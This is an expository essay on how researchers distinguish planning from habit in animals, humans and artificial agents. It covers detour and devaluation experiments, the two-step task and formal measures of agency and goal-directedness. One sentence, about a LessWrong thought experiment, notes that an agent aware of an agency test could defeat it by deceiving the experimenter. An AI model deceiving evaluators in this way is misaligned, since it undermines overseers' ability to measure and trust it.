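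Cross and Jackson regard the whole series as evidence of planning, and reject the idea that a small-brained animal must be relying on simple rules. Others think that wall-following and visual scanning could be enough to explain the results. Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath (2017), in *The detour paradigm in animal cognition*, report a robot experiment that supports the sceptics on a related task. In the original task, a chick saw its goal through a barrier, turned its back on it and chose among four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Of 24 robots given the same task, 22 chose a correct compartment, although they had no map or internal record of where the goal was. If the robots had chosen at random, a result at least that good would be expected less than once in 50,000 repeats of the experiment. Kabadayi and colleagues point out that this shows chicks don't need a mental representation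 to solve the task, but doesn't show how they do solve it. The robots did not attempt the spiders' task, in which the prey disappears and the correct side changes at random.

### Mice that run round a missing wall

Removing a barrier can reveal what an animal has stored. Mice are useful for this because a sudden threatening noise sends them running to a shelter. *Rapid Spatial Learning Controls Instinctive Defensive Behavior in Mice* (2017) shows that they run to reach safety, not just to get away from the noise. The mice always fled when they heard the noise in the open, but only 6% of the time when they were already in the shelter, where it was about as loud.

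Mice also take the layout into account. In *Innate heuristics and fast learning support escape route selection in mice* (2022), mice had about ten minutes to explore an arena in which the direct path towards the shelter was a dead end and a path on each side was open. When threatened, they took a side path in 82% of 61 trials. Another group, tested with the direct path open, took it in 60% of 47 trials. A mouse could do this by planning with a map or, since it had been able to try all the paths, by remembering which ones had been good.

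Shamash and colleagues distinguished between some of these possibilities in *Mice Learn Multi-Step Routes by Memorizing Subgoal Locations* (2021). They placed a wall between the mice and a shelter. At first, the mice fled towards the shelter and went around the wall when they reached it. Within 20 minutes, they were running directly to one of the wall's edges and from there to the shelter. When the researchers removed the wall, the mice still ran to where the edge had been.

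A mouse would have run straight to the shelter if it responded only to what was in front of it, or if it planned a new route from an up-to-date map. But at least three kinds of system would go round the missing wall, and the grid shows how to tell them apart. Suppose the agents learned their route with the three-cell wall in place, and the wall is now gone. The food is at (5,3). The edge-seeker heads first for (3,5), the square just above the old wall, and then for the food, using B's rule both times. The last agent repeats the eight moves that C made when the wall was there.

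| Agent | Start at (1,3) | Start at (0,3) | Start at (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, with the wall deleted from its map | 4 steps | 5 steps | 2 steps |
| C, with the wall still on its map | 8 steps | 9 steps | 2 steps |
| Edge-seeker | 8 steps | 9 steps | 6 steps |
| Replays C's eight moves | 8 steps | ends at (4,3) | ends at (6,4) |

From the usual start, only the planner with a current map takes the short route. Moving the start one square to the left identifies the agent that replays its moves, because it stops one square short of the food. Starting beyond the old wall identifies the edge-seeker, because it goes back to an edge it doesn't need to pass.

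The group's later paper, *Mice identify subgoal locations through an action-driven mapping process* (2023), reports evidence on both changes. The earlier work had found that mice store the edge as a place in the arena, not as a body movement, which rules out simple replay. In the new experiment, the researchers startled eight mice when they were on the shelter's side of the missing wall. Over 28 escapes, the mice did not run to the old edge first. Whether they go to the edge when they flee therefore depends on where they are in relation to the layout.

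That leaves two candidates: a planner with an out-of-date map, and an animal that uses a stored subgoal only from the far side of the wall. On the grid, moving the food to (5,1) would distinguish them. From (1,3), C with the old map would pass below where the wall had been and arrive in 6 steps, while an agent that still went through (3,5) would take 10.

For the 2023 paper, researchers interfered with learning. They used brain stimulation to interrupt the mice's runs towards the wall's edges during exploration. These mice did not learn the subgoal, but interrupting several other kinds of movement did not prevent learning. An animal that built its map just by looking would not need to make those runs. The researchers concluded that the mice learn subgoals through their own actions and then fit them into a map. On this account, a fleeing mouse neither works out the whole route afresh nor repeats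 a fixed chain of movements.

### The wasp that was said to repeat itself

The best-known story about an animal that fails after a small change is about *Sphex*, a digger wasp. The wasp brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If someone moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual telling, she repeats this every time the experimenter moves the cricket. The philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made the story famous, and other writers have used it to argue that apparently intelligent insect behaviour is really mechanical.

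Fred Keijzer's *The Sphex Story* (2013) traces the evidence from the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre's 1879 report through studies up to 1985. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket about forty times, and she inspected the burrow each time. But wasps from another colony gave up the routine after two or three displacements and dragged the cricket straight in. Keijzer found that the results of later studies were mixed too. Endless repetition was not the standard response, but people who retold the story left out the wasps that changed their behaviour.

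Even the wasp in the story would pass the test of persistence, because she brings the cricket back to the burrow every time. But she doesn't seem to use the fact that she has just inspected the burrow. It is hard to say whether that is a mistake, since something has been interfering with her prey and another look might be worthwhile. To find out, an experimenter would need to know what the inspection is for and whether the wasp treats a moved cricket as a new delivery.

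### What else a barrier measures

Animals can also fail at a barrier for reasons that have little to do with planning. Kabadayi and colleagues found at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. Animals often do worse when they can see the goal more clearly. Cats, chickens, dogs, mice and human infants find an opaque barrier easier to get round than a nearly identical transparent one. Many researchers conclude that the animal knows the way round but lacks the inhibition, or ability to hold back a strong response, to stop itself from going straight for the food. Moving the goal further away makes the detour easier, which fits this explanation.

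Transparency is another problem, because an animal that has never met glass has no reason to expect that something it can see through will stop it. It sees a clear path but feels the glass with its nose, and it may need experience to resolve the conflict. A glass barrier therefore also tests perception and past experience. An opaque barrier reduces both problems, but it also hides the goal, so the animal has to remember where the goal is.

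How well chickens get around a barrier depends on the test conditions. Wolfgang Köhler, who studied detours in the early twentieth century, found that chickens often ran at the fence, while dogs and chimpanzees usually went round it. Later researchers found that chicks only a few days old could do well. Chickens do better when the bars of a fence are horizontal, probably because a moving bird sees the goal more clearly through vertical ones. They do worse when they are afraid, for instance when alone in a strange place. A ranking of species by detour performance could therefore partly reflect the choice of fence.

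Cross and colleagues use the point about inhibition to defend the spider experiments. In the usual barrier test, an animal repeatedly tries to go straight ahead before it goes round. *Portia* mostly looked first and then walked, so its success had little to do with overcoming an impulse. But that success doesn't show that it would do well at a glass barrier. Tarsitano and Jackson noted in 1997 that nobody had tested whether *Portia* could get round an impassable barrier.

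Success is also ambiguous, because the animal may have learned the detour over repeated trials. The psychologist Clark Hull explained how this could happen without insight. Each time the animal bumps into the barrier, its tendency to take the direct path weakens, until it is weaker than the tendency to take the indirect path and the animal goes round. Someone who sees only that moment may think the animal has suddenly understood the problem. Köhler therefore regarded success on the first attempt as the telling case. A first success can still be luck, so experimenters need to test many inexperienced animals once each, as in the spider studies.

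How much planning to assume before seeing the results is also open to dispute. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* (2017) argues that the starting hypothesis should draw on what is already known about an animal and its way of life. *Portia* has excellent eyesight and hunts many kinds of dangerous, unevenly scattered prey, so the paper considers it reasonable to expect complex abilities. Such background knowledge can make one explanation more plausible, but it can't replace a test for which the two explanations predict different results. *Portia* would have the same eyesight and prey whether it planned its route or only traced a walkway by eye.

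At a junction where only one path leads to hidden food, a rat sometimes stops and looks back and forth before it moves. Kabadayi and colleagues describe recordings made during these pauses from place cells, neurons in the hippocampus whose activity normally corresponds to where the rat is. The cells' activity instead represented what lay ahead, as if the rat were considering each path in turn. Rats pause mostly when the problem is new and stop pausing after repeated trials, so the same rat may deliberate on its first runs through a maze and follow a habit on later ones.

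## Habit and planning behind the same choice

Two hungry rats can press a lever for food at the same rate for different reasons. One may press because pressing was rewarded in the past and the sight of the lever is now enough to trigger the press. The other may press because it expects food and wants it.

Researchers call the first way of choosing model-free and the second model-based. A model-free system stores a value for each action, and raises or lowers it according to what follows. A model-based system works out an action's value when it needs it, using a world model and the current worth of the outcome. For a lever that can only produce food, the calculation is short:

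value of pressing = P(food | press) × value of the food

An experimenter can change either factor and see whether the pressing changes too. The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson proposed two similar conditions. As *GOALIATH* restates them, an action is goal-directed if the agent knows how the action relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and wants the outcome (the desire criterion).

### Spoiling the food

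Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed the value of the food, a method called outcome devaluation. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food for free. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. When the rats could press the lever again, but received no food, those averse to the earned food pressed less than the controls.

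Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) report in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* that the aversion came from injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rat must learn the aversion away from the lever, because if it pressed, ate and then felt ill, the illness could directly weaken the habit of pressing, and rats acting from habit would press less, just as planning rats would. The control group has been ill too, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference. Adams and Dickinson also checked afterwards that the two aversions were about equally strong.

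Withholding the food during the test matters most, because delivering it can make habit look like planning. Suppose pressing has always brought food, so a habit-driven rat has a stored value of 1 for pressing. After each press, that value moves halfway towards the worth of what the press brought. If the test delivers food, a habit-driven rat with the aversion gets something worth 0, so its stored value falls to 0.5 and then 0.25. A habit-driven control rat still likes the food, so its value stays at 1. The two groups soon press at different rates, although neither rat looked ahead. If the test delivers nothing, both values fall in the same way and no difference appears. A rat with the aversion that uses the food's current worth should still press less from the start.

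Rats have behaved like the habit-driven pair in this calculation. In *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats with an aversion to sucrose pellets pressed the lever about as much as controls when no pellets were delivered. Once the researchers delivered pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. An experimenter who ran only the test with pellets would have concluded that these rats were goal-directed.

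Many laboratories now feed an animal until it is full on one food instead of making it ill. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* (2026), mice had an hour of unlimited access to either the pellets they had worked for or ordinary grain, then five minutes with a lever that delivered nothing. On the second day, the researchers swapped the foods. The grain makes the mice equally full without making them tired of the pellets.

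### What passing and failing can mean

A rat may keep pressing because it doesn't yet know that the food has become unpleasant. In earlier experiments that Balleine and colleagues describe, rats drank sucrose, became ill once, and went on pressing for it as before. They pressed less only if they had tasted the sucrose again between the illness and the test. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a rat has to experience the food's new value before it can use that value to choose. Without the second taste, a rat that chooses by expected value would look as if it were acting from habit.

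The result can also depend on which action the experimenter counts. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence for sucrose, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever. After one bout of illness, the rats did less of the second action but not of the first. In another experiment, letting rats taste the sucrose again reduced the first action but not the second. Balleine and colleagues favour the explanation that the prospect of nearby food drives the last action directly, while the earlier action depends on what the rat has learned about the food's value. If so, a drop in the last action before the food is weak evidence that the rat is weighing up a result.

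An agent can cleanly pass the spoiled-food test without searching through possible futures. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) discusses the successor representation, a stored summary of which situations tend to follow from the present one. Multiplying each entry by the current worth of that situation gives an up-to-date value, so an agent with such a table stops working for spoiled food at once. The table is a simple world model, but the agent can learn it by gradually correcting errors, as model-free systems do. A new wall would reveal that the agent isn't searching, because the entries would be out of date until it had tried the new routes.

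### More practice, more habit?

Moderately trained rats pressed the lever less after the food was devalued, but Adams reported in 1982 that more extensively trained rats did not. Dickinson argued in 1985 that this was because a well-trained rat presses so steadily that it no longer experiences how pressing more or less changes what it gets, and not because of the amount of training itself. In support, he pointed out that even brief training can produce a habit if the rate of pressing has little effect on the rate of reward.

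The effect has been hard to reproduce in people. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) and found only one experiment that had produced it, a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues. They also reported five failed attempts of their own to produce it.

In the first experiment, 74 students avoided unpleasant shocks to the wrists by pressing foot pedals. One group practised responding to each wrist's signal twice, and the other 33 times. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students they had done so. Responses to that wrist's signal dropped by 74% on average, against 2% for the other wrist, and the amount of practice made no significant difference to this gap. A second experiment used loud noise and up to 96 trials per signal, and a third used coins that lost their value. Neither showed that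 more practice strengthened habits.

The last two failures were attempts to repeat the 2009 experiment, in which people press keys for snacks and then eat their fill of one snack. In one attempt, the group that trained for three days averaged 11,407 presses and the group that trained for one day averaged 2,105, but both groups cut back on the unwanted snack to a similar degree.

People in all five experiments made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, as they would if acting out of habit, but extra practice didn't reliably increase these responses. De Wit and colleagues acknowledge that even longer training might have done so. They also point out that the test defines habit as the absence of goal-directed control, so a person who keeps responding may have a strong habit or may be bad at overriding a weak one. The same ambiguity applies to earlier studies of obsessive-compulsive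 disorder, in which patients kept avoiding shocks that could no longer reach them. De Wit and colleagues think impaired goal-directed control explains those results better than unusually strong habits do.

Two newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) moved the training from the laboratory to a phone game, and longer training did make people less sensitive to devaluation. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) produced inflexible responses in a single session of about an hour. That result needs confirmation, because the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another, and they haven't yet compared the method with other habit tasks or with habits in daily life. Practice now seems able to make people less flexible, but the amount needed depends heavily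 on the task.

### Making the action pointless

The other factor in the calculation is the probability that pressing brings food. In contingency degradation, pressing still brings food as often as before, but the experimenter also gives food without a press. Stopping the food altogether would not distinguish planning from habit, because a habit would fade too.

The human version in *Cortical glutamate and GABA are related to compulsive behaviour* runs in one-second trials. At first, pressing the space bar earns 20 pence 60% of the time. Later there is also a free reward, with a probability of 30% and then 60%. What pressing gains is the difference

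ΔP = P(reward | press) − P(reward | no press)

which goes from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0. At the end, a participant who understands the situation has no reason to press. But money still follows a press at least as often as it did before, so a habit that depends only on what follows a press should survive.

Free food could also reduce pressing by filling the animal up. *Controlling one's world*, a study of primates, controls for this with two kinds of juice. In one session, the free juice is the same kind the animal works for, which makes working pointless. In the comparison session, the free juice is the other kind, so the animal drinks extra but still has to work to get the first kind.

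Contingency degradation is weaker evidence of planning than devaluation, because the animal still receives rewards after the change and can learn from them. Suppose a model-free learner stores one value for pressing and another for waiting. As it waits and receives free money, its value for waiting gradually rises from 0 to 0.6, the same as its value for pressing. If pressing takes any effort, the learner then stops pressing, as a planner would, but without predicting the outcome of either action.

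Experimenters can ask human participants what they know as well as watch what they do. In *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* (2019), participants judged how far pressing caused the reward after each block. As the title indicates, what people with the disorder knew did not match what they did. A person can apparently have the relevant part of a world model without it controlling their behaviour.

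*The Intentional Agency Experiment*, a post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel on the online forum LessWrong, takes the idea further by replacing experience with information. It is a thought experiment about whether a system has some goal G. The system first chooses among its possible actions. If it doesn't choose the action a* that makes G most likely, so that

P(G | do(a*)) ≥ P(G | do(a)) for every available action a

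then it doesn't have the goal. If it does choose a*, the experimenter tells it that P(G | a*) = 0, meaning that this action cannot bring about G, and lets it choose again. A system with the goal should move to its next-best action. The more rounds it passes, the more agency Gietelink Oldenziel assigns to it, on a scale that runs from rocks through ants to humans.

Contingency degradation makes the alternative just as good as the action, whereas this experiment makes the action itself useless. The system has had no chance to learn from the change, so its next choice must depend on information it already has, as in a devaluation test without food. On the empty grid with the food at (5,3), an experimenter could tell C that going right is useless by adding (2,3) to its list of walls. C would then go up, but B would go right again because it can't store this information.

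The thought experiment is hard to apply because most systems can't be told anything. For an ant heading towards sugar, Gietelink Oldenziel suggests blocking the route, but this turns the thought experiment back into a barrier test, which wall-followers can pass. He also accepts that an agent would defeat the test if it knew about it and wanted to deceive the experimenter.

A commenter on the post, gworley, objected that choosing a worse action doesn't show that a system lacks the goal unless we assume something about how it makes choices. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that within his model this is a matter of definition. That makes the model consistent, but the objection still matters in practice because B pursues the food and yet pushes against the wall. The post suggests relaxing the rule to accept nearly optimal choices and to allow time to think, but neither change would lead the rule to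 recognise B's goal.

### Two choices in a row

A devaluation test works well only once per animal, because the animal learns from the test. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed the two-step task, which yields some evidence on nearly every trial.

A participant first chooses between two options, L and R. Each leads to one of two screens, pink or blue. L leads to pink 70% of the time and to blue 30% of the time, and R does the reverse. On that screen, the participant chooses again between two options, each of which may pay out money. The 70/30 split never changes, but the chances of payment drift slowly, so the participant always has something new to learn.

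The informative trials are those on which the less likely screen appears. Suppose a participant chooses L, lands on blue, picks an option there and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose L again, because a reward followed that choice. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose R, because R is the best way to return to the blue screen, where it won.

To put numbers on this, suppose the best option on each second screen has a value of 0.5 and the other option 0.2. The stored model-free values of L and R are also 0.5. A win counts as 1, a loss as 0, and each learner moves the relevant value halfway towards the result. After the win on blue, the best option there is worth 0.75, and the model-based values are

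L = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575

R = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675

so the model-based learner switches to R. The model-free learner has raised L from 0.5 to 0.75 and left R alone, so it stays with L. The same arithmetic covers the other possible results of choosing L.

| Result after choosing L | Model-based L, R | Next choice | Model-free L, R | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pink, win | 0.675, 0.575 | L | 0.75, 0.5 | L |
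| blue, win | 0.575, 0.675 | R | 0.75, 0.5 | L |
| pink, no win | 0.325, 0.425 | R | 0.25, 0.5 | R |
| blue, no win | 0.425, 0.325 | L | 0.25, 0.5 | R |

The two learners agree when L leads to pink and disagree when it leads to blue. Real choices are noisy, so researchers measure how often people repeat their first choice after each kind of result.

Daw and colleagues gave 17 people 201 trials each and found signs of both habit and planning. Participants tended to repeat a choice that had led to a win, as a model-free learner would. But the effect of winning also depended on whether the likely or the unlikely screen had appeared, which a purely model-free learner of this kind would ignore. The researchers then fitted a weighted average of the model-free and model-based values to the choices. The median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based.

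With these weights, the average after the win on blue is 0.68 for L and 0.57 for R. After a win on pink, it would be 0.72 for L and 0.53 for R. A typical participant would therefore lean towards L in both cases, but less strongly after blue, the unlikely screen. Participants varied a good deal. Ten of the 17 showed the model-based pattern, and seven of those ten also showed the model-free one.

Brain scans did not separate the two systems either. Daw and colleagues expected activity in the ventral striatum, a region that responds to unexpected reward, to follow only the model-free values. It followed a mixture of model-free and model-based values, in about the proportions that best explained each person's choices. They took this as evidence against a separate model-free learner in the brain.

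### Habits that imitate planning

All these conclusions assume that a model-free learner stores just one value for L and one for R. It can do much better if it treats the result of the previous trial as part of its present situation and stores separate values for L and R after a win on blue, after a loss on blue, and so on. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, used simulations to show that model-free strategies can pass for model-based ones under certain conditions.

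For such a learner, the useful habit is to choose R after a win on blue or a loss on pink, and L otherwise. This matches the model-based choice in all four rows of the table. The learner only has to learn that choosing R in those situations has led to reward, and can do so without knowing that R usually leads to blue.

Finding this out by trial and error takes a long time, however. Suppose one of the second screens pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the learner doesn't know which is which. After a win on blue, there is a 75% chance that blue is the good screen, so R pays 55% of the time on average and L 45%. Spreading 201 trials over four kinds of previous result leaves about 50 for each kind, too few to detect a 10-point difference reliably. A habit that imitates planning is therefore a more serious worry for animals trained over thousands of trials than for the participants of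 Daw and colleagues. But a person could also work out the habit from the instructions, which would take some planning at the outset and none afterwards.

Akam and colleagues also warn that seemingly harmless changes to the task can produce misleading correlations. As an extreme case, suppose that for a long stretch blue gives a reward 80% of the time and pink 20%, and an agent chooses R on 80% of trials, whatever happened last. It repeats its first choice 76% of the time after a win on the likely screen or a loss on the unlikely one, but only 50% of the time after the other two results. Researchers take this pattern as the mark of planning, but this agent doesn't even learn. The pattern arises because a win on the likely screen usually follows a choice of R, which the agent tends to repeat. If we look only at trials on which it chose R, the repetition rate is 80% after every result and the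 pattern disappears. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (2018) makes the more general point that changes to the task alter the results to expect from each strategy.

*The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021) used an improved design that occasionally reversed the transitions, so that the option that had usually led to one screen now usually led to the other. The useful habit of choosing R after a win on blue then stops working, because R now mostly leads to pink. A planner that has noticed the reversal chooses L. To keep up, the habit learner would have to include in its description of the situation which option currently leads where, which is the same information that makes up a planner's world model.

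### Planners that look like creatures of habit

Planning can also be mistaken for habit, as Feher da Silva and Hare argued in 2020. When they used a story about magic carpets to explain every part of the task, participants chose in a mostly model-based way. *The influence of aerobic exercise on model-based decision making in women* (2023), which used the same instructions, summarises their conclusion that much of the apparently model-free behaviour in earlier studies probably came from people who hadn't fully understood the task or were planning with the wrong model of it.

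The worked trial shows how this could happen. Suppose a participant believes that an unlikely screen means the links have just swapped. After choosing L and winning on blue, she thinks L now leads to blue 70% of the time. She values L at 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.675 and R at 0.575, so she repeats L. After a loss on blue, she switches to R. Her choices match the model-free learner's in every row of the table, although she computes each one from a model. In a version of the task with reversals, she would sometimes be right that the links had swapped.

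*Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers another possibility, that people store the two choices as a single sequence. If "L, then the top option" was just rewarded, they may repeat the whole sequence, which would also look like simple reinforcement of L.

People who understand the task may still not bother to plan. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* (2016) found in simulations that planning did not improve results in the original task. A participant who noticed this would have little reason to plan. The 39% weight is therefore a poor estimate of how much people can plan.

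Recent versions deal with some of these problems. In *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control* (2026), the split is 80/20, and participants are told the structure in advance and complete 500 trials after 25 practice trials. The explanation should mean fewer people plan with the wrong model. But the transitions are still fixed, so the habit of choosing by where the last win occurred would still work, and the longer session and sharper split make it easier to learn. *Cognitive arbitration between candidate dimensions of psychopathology* (2025) used versions of the task to measure planning in five samples. How far such scores can be trusted depends on the version and on what participants were told.

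A person's scores on the two-step task and outcome devaluation agree only in part, which suggests that the two tests don't measure the same two systems. De Wit and colleagues cite two studies in which people with higher model-based scores adjusted better to devaluation, but model-free scores were unrelated to how well people adjusted. In an exploratory analysis, the 2023 phone study found instead that model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour, and that model-based learning was associated with neither habitual nor goal-directed behaviour. A high model-free score is therefore not good evidence that someone is acting from habit.

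*Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes a variant by Gläscher and colleagues that avoids many of these ambiguities by concentrating on the first choice. Participants first learned thoroughly where each initial option led, and the researchers then told them what the second-stage results were worth. No reward had yet strengthened either option, so participants had to combine the two pieces of information to make a good first choice. A stored successor table would be enough for that, but a simple habit would not. The model-based influence was strongest at the start and then declined steeply, so an average over the whole session would have understated its initial strength.

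## Scoring a movement as agent-like or device-like

Experimenters who spoil a rat's food want to know what kind of process made the rat press the lever. Some philosophers and computer scientists instead think an observer may call a system an agent whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. The observer then relies only on the system's behaviour and their own assumptions about it. The philosopher Ned Block disagrees, holding that the internal process matters however well the system behaves.

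The best-known version of the view is Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and what the system is made of. The design stance uses what the system was designed to do. The intentional stance means treating the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will act sensibly on them.

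Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, discuss three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws give a falling stone's path directly, whereas saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits a game-playing computer, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than any account of its workings. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, considers the stance increasingly useful for AI agents too. For example, when an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do.

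### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned the physical and intentional stances into two kinds of hypothesis about a system's outputs. The observer can describe the system as a device, by directly specifying its response to each history of inputs, or as an agent, by specifying only a goal and working out which actions would serve it. The observer then compares how well the two kinds of description predicted what the system did.

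In symbols, let x be the inputs the system received and y the actions it took. Each device description d gives y some probability, and the observer averages these probabilities using weights w_d that express how plausible each description was beforehand. The observer does the same for each goal u:

```
M_d(y|x) = Σ_d  w_d · P(y | x, d)        devices
M_g(y|x) = Σ_u  w_u · P(y | x, u)        agents

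P(agent | x, y) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)
```

The last line is Bayes' rule, with agent and device descriptions equally likely at the start. The probability that the system is an agent is the probability of the observed movement under the agent descriptions, divided by the sum of that probability and the movement's probability under the device descriptions.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to the kind of square in front of it, which gives 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion fixed rules. An agent could have one of four goals, one for each balloon. Both could make mistakes at an unknown rate.

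The results are negative log likelihoods, −ln M, so a lower number means a better prediction. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the device descriptions scored 18.16 and the agent descriptions 11.31. The difference is 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940, so the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The last column of the table converts the other differences the same way.

| Movement | Device | Agent | Odds |
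|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 300 million to 1 for a device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Turning at each wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for a device |
| 100 random moves | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

These verdicts mostly match what a person would say. The odds reflect how much evidence has built up, not how well the system pursues its goal, so the wandering 66-step route gets much higher odds of being an agent's than the direct one. Neither kind of description predicted the wandering route well. The log loss per step was 1.09 for the agent descriptions and 1.27 for the device descriptions, compared with ln 4, or 1.39, for guessing among four moves at random.

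The random moves show this more clearly. Giving every move a probability of 1/4 would score 138.63 over 100 steps, which is better than both descriptions. The formula still assigns a 92% probability to the device description, because it compares only those two descriptions.

### The score on Kind's grid

Applying the same method to Kind's agents shows more clearly what it measures. Suppose the observer considers only one goal, the food, and the agent starts facing right.

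In the open grid, A, B and C all go right four times. The device descriptions start by treating all four moves as equally likely when the system has just moved right and the next square is empty, so they give "right" a probability of 1/4. This rises to 2/5 after they have seen it once and 3/6 after they have seen it twice. On the fourth move the food is in front, which is a new situation, so the probability is 1/4 again. The product of these probabilities is 1/80. The agent descriptions start by giving a probability of 1/2 to the system making a best move towards the food, and this rises to 2/3, 3/4 and 4/5 as it keeps making such moves. The product is 1/5. The odds are therefore 16 to 1 that the system is an agent, and they are the same for A, even though its code never uses the food's position.

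The next table adds the other runs. When several moves are equally good, the agent descriptions split the probability among them. For systems that get stuck, the table covers the first eight moves.

| Run | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, open grid | 1/80 | 1/5 | 16 to 1 for an agent |
| A, food moved to (1,5) | 1/1,120 | 1/3,456 | 3 to 1 for a device |
| B and C, food moved to (1,5) | 1/16 | 1/3 | 5 to 1 for an agent |
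| A and B at the three-cell wall | 1/480 | 1/27,648 | 58 to 1 for a device |
| C at the three-cell wall | 1/44,800 | 1/108 | 415 to 1 for an agent |
| D at the three-cell wall | 1/96,000 | 1/216 | 444 to 1 for an agent |

B runs the same code every time, but it scores as agent-like in two runs and device-like in the third. D, the wall-follower that never predicts anything, scores slightly more agent-like than C, the planner. So a high score is no evidence of planning. Because the formula uses only the path, a greedy walker and a planner that take the same path must get the same score.

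Orseau and colleagues point out that a system can be very well suited to the intentional stance even if it is entirely reactive. Their example is the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas its goal of winning is simple to state. Agency in their sense therefore depends on how simply a goal explains a system's behaviour.

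### What the observer puts in

The verdict also depends on which descriptions the observer includes. D looks like an agent partly because its rule needs more memory than any device on the list has. If the observer added D's own rule to the devices with a weight of 1/10, the device descriptions together would give D's path a probability of at least 1/10, and the odds would shift to more than 20 to 1 in favour of a device.

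Something similar happened in one run of the original experiments, where the triangle headed for one balloon but turned towards another before reaching it. The device descriptions scored 64.49. Agent descriptions with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, which would favour a device at odds of about a trillion to 1. Allowing the agent to change its goal now and then lowered the agent score for the same movement to 30.30, and the odds became about 700 trillion to 1 in favour of an agent.

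A more principled observer might include every rule that a computer could follow, and halve a rule's weight for each extra bit needed to write it down. Orseau and colleagues considered this option, but one of those device programs takes a goal as input and works out the best actions, so any agent can be redescribed as a device using a fixed number of extra bits. Weighting programs by their running time as well lowers the weight of that redescription, but it can make everything look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating by doubling the penalty for complicated goals. That is reasonable, but it means the observer is choosing where to draw the line between agents and devices.

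The observer also has to assume what the agent believes. At the three-cell wall, C with an empty map makes the same moves as B, so it also gets 58 to 1 for a device. But if the observer works out the best moves from C's map instead of the real grid, every push against the wall counts as a best move. The run then has a probability of 1/9 on the agent side, and the odds become 53 to 1 for an agent. B would get the same odds if the observer assumed it believed the grid was open, even though B has no beliefs about walls. As Levine notes, the same behaviour is consistent with many combinations of a goal and a model of the world.

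In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) let the observer choose both the goal and the environment that the system supposedly believes it is in. They prove that any deterministic behaviour is the uniquely best behaviour for some such combination. To make A ideally rational, for example, the observer supposes A believes that a single move in any direction but right would make success permanently impossible.

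This result means that behaving optimally for some goal isn't enough to identify an agent, since every deterministic system does so. McGregor and colleagues call it a challenge that the 2018 approach would have to overcome. The grid experiments avoid the problem by allowing only four goals and a known environment, so most movements fit none of the goals. But the experimenters chose those restrictions. McGregor and colleagues accept that nobody would find it useful to attribute such a strange belief to A, and say that their framework can't yet show which attributions are better. They suspect that the answer depends on how much a real system can remember and compute.

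### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how strongly a system pursues a goal and does not use the device hypotheses. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts the system's decisions than random guessing does.

A goal alone doesn't predict behaviour, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each level of success at the goal, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that achieves that level, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the competence. For a single decision, these policies have the form

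π_β(d) ∝ e^(β × expected utility of d)

where utility is a number for how good an outcome is and β is the degree of competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action becomes certain. The measure uses whichever β fits the system best:

MEG = max over β of the average of Σ [log π_β(d) − log(1/n)]

The sum runs over the system's decisions, and n is the number of options at each one.

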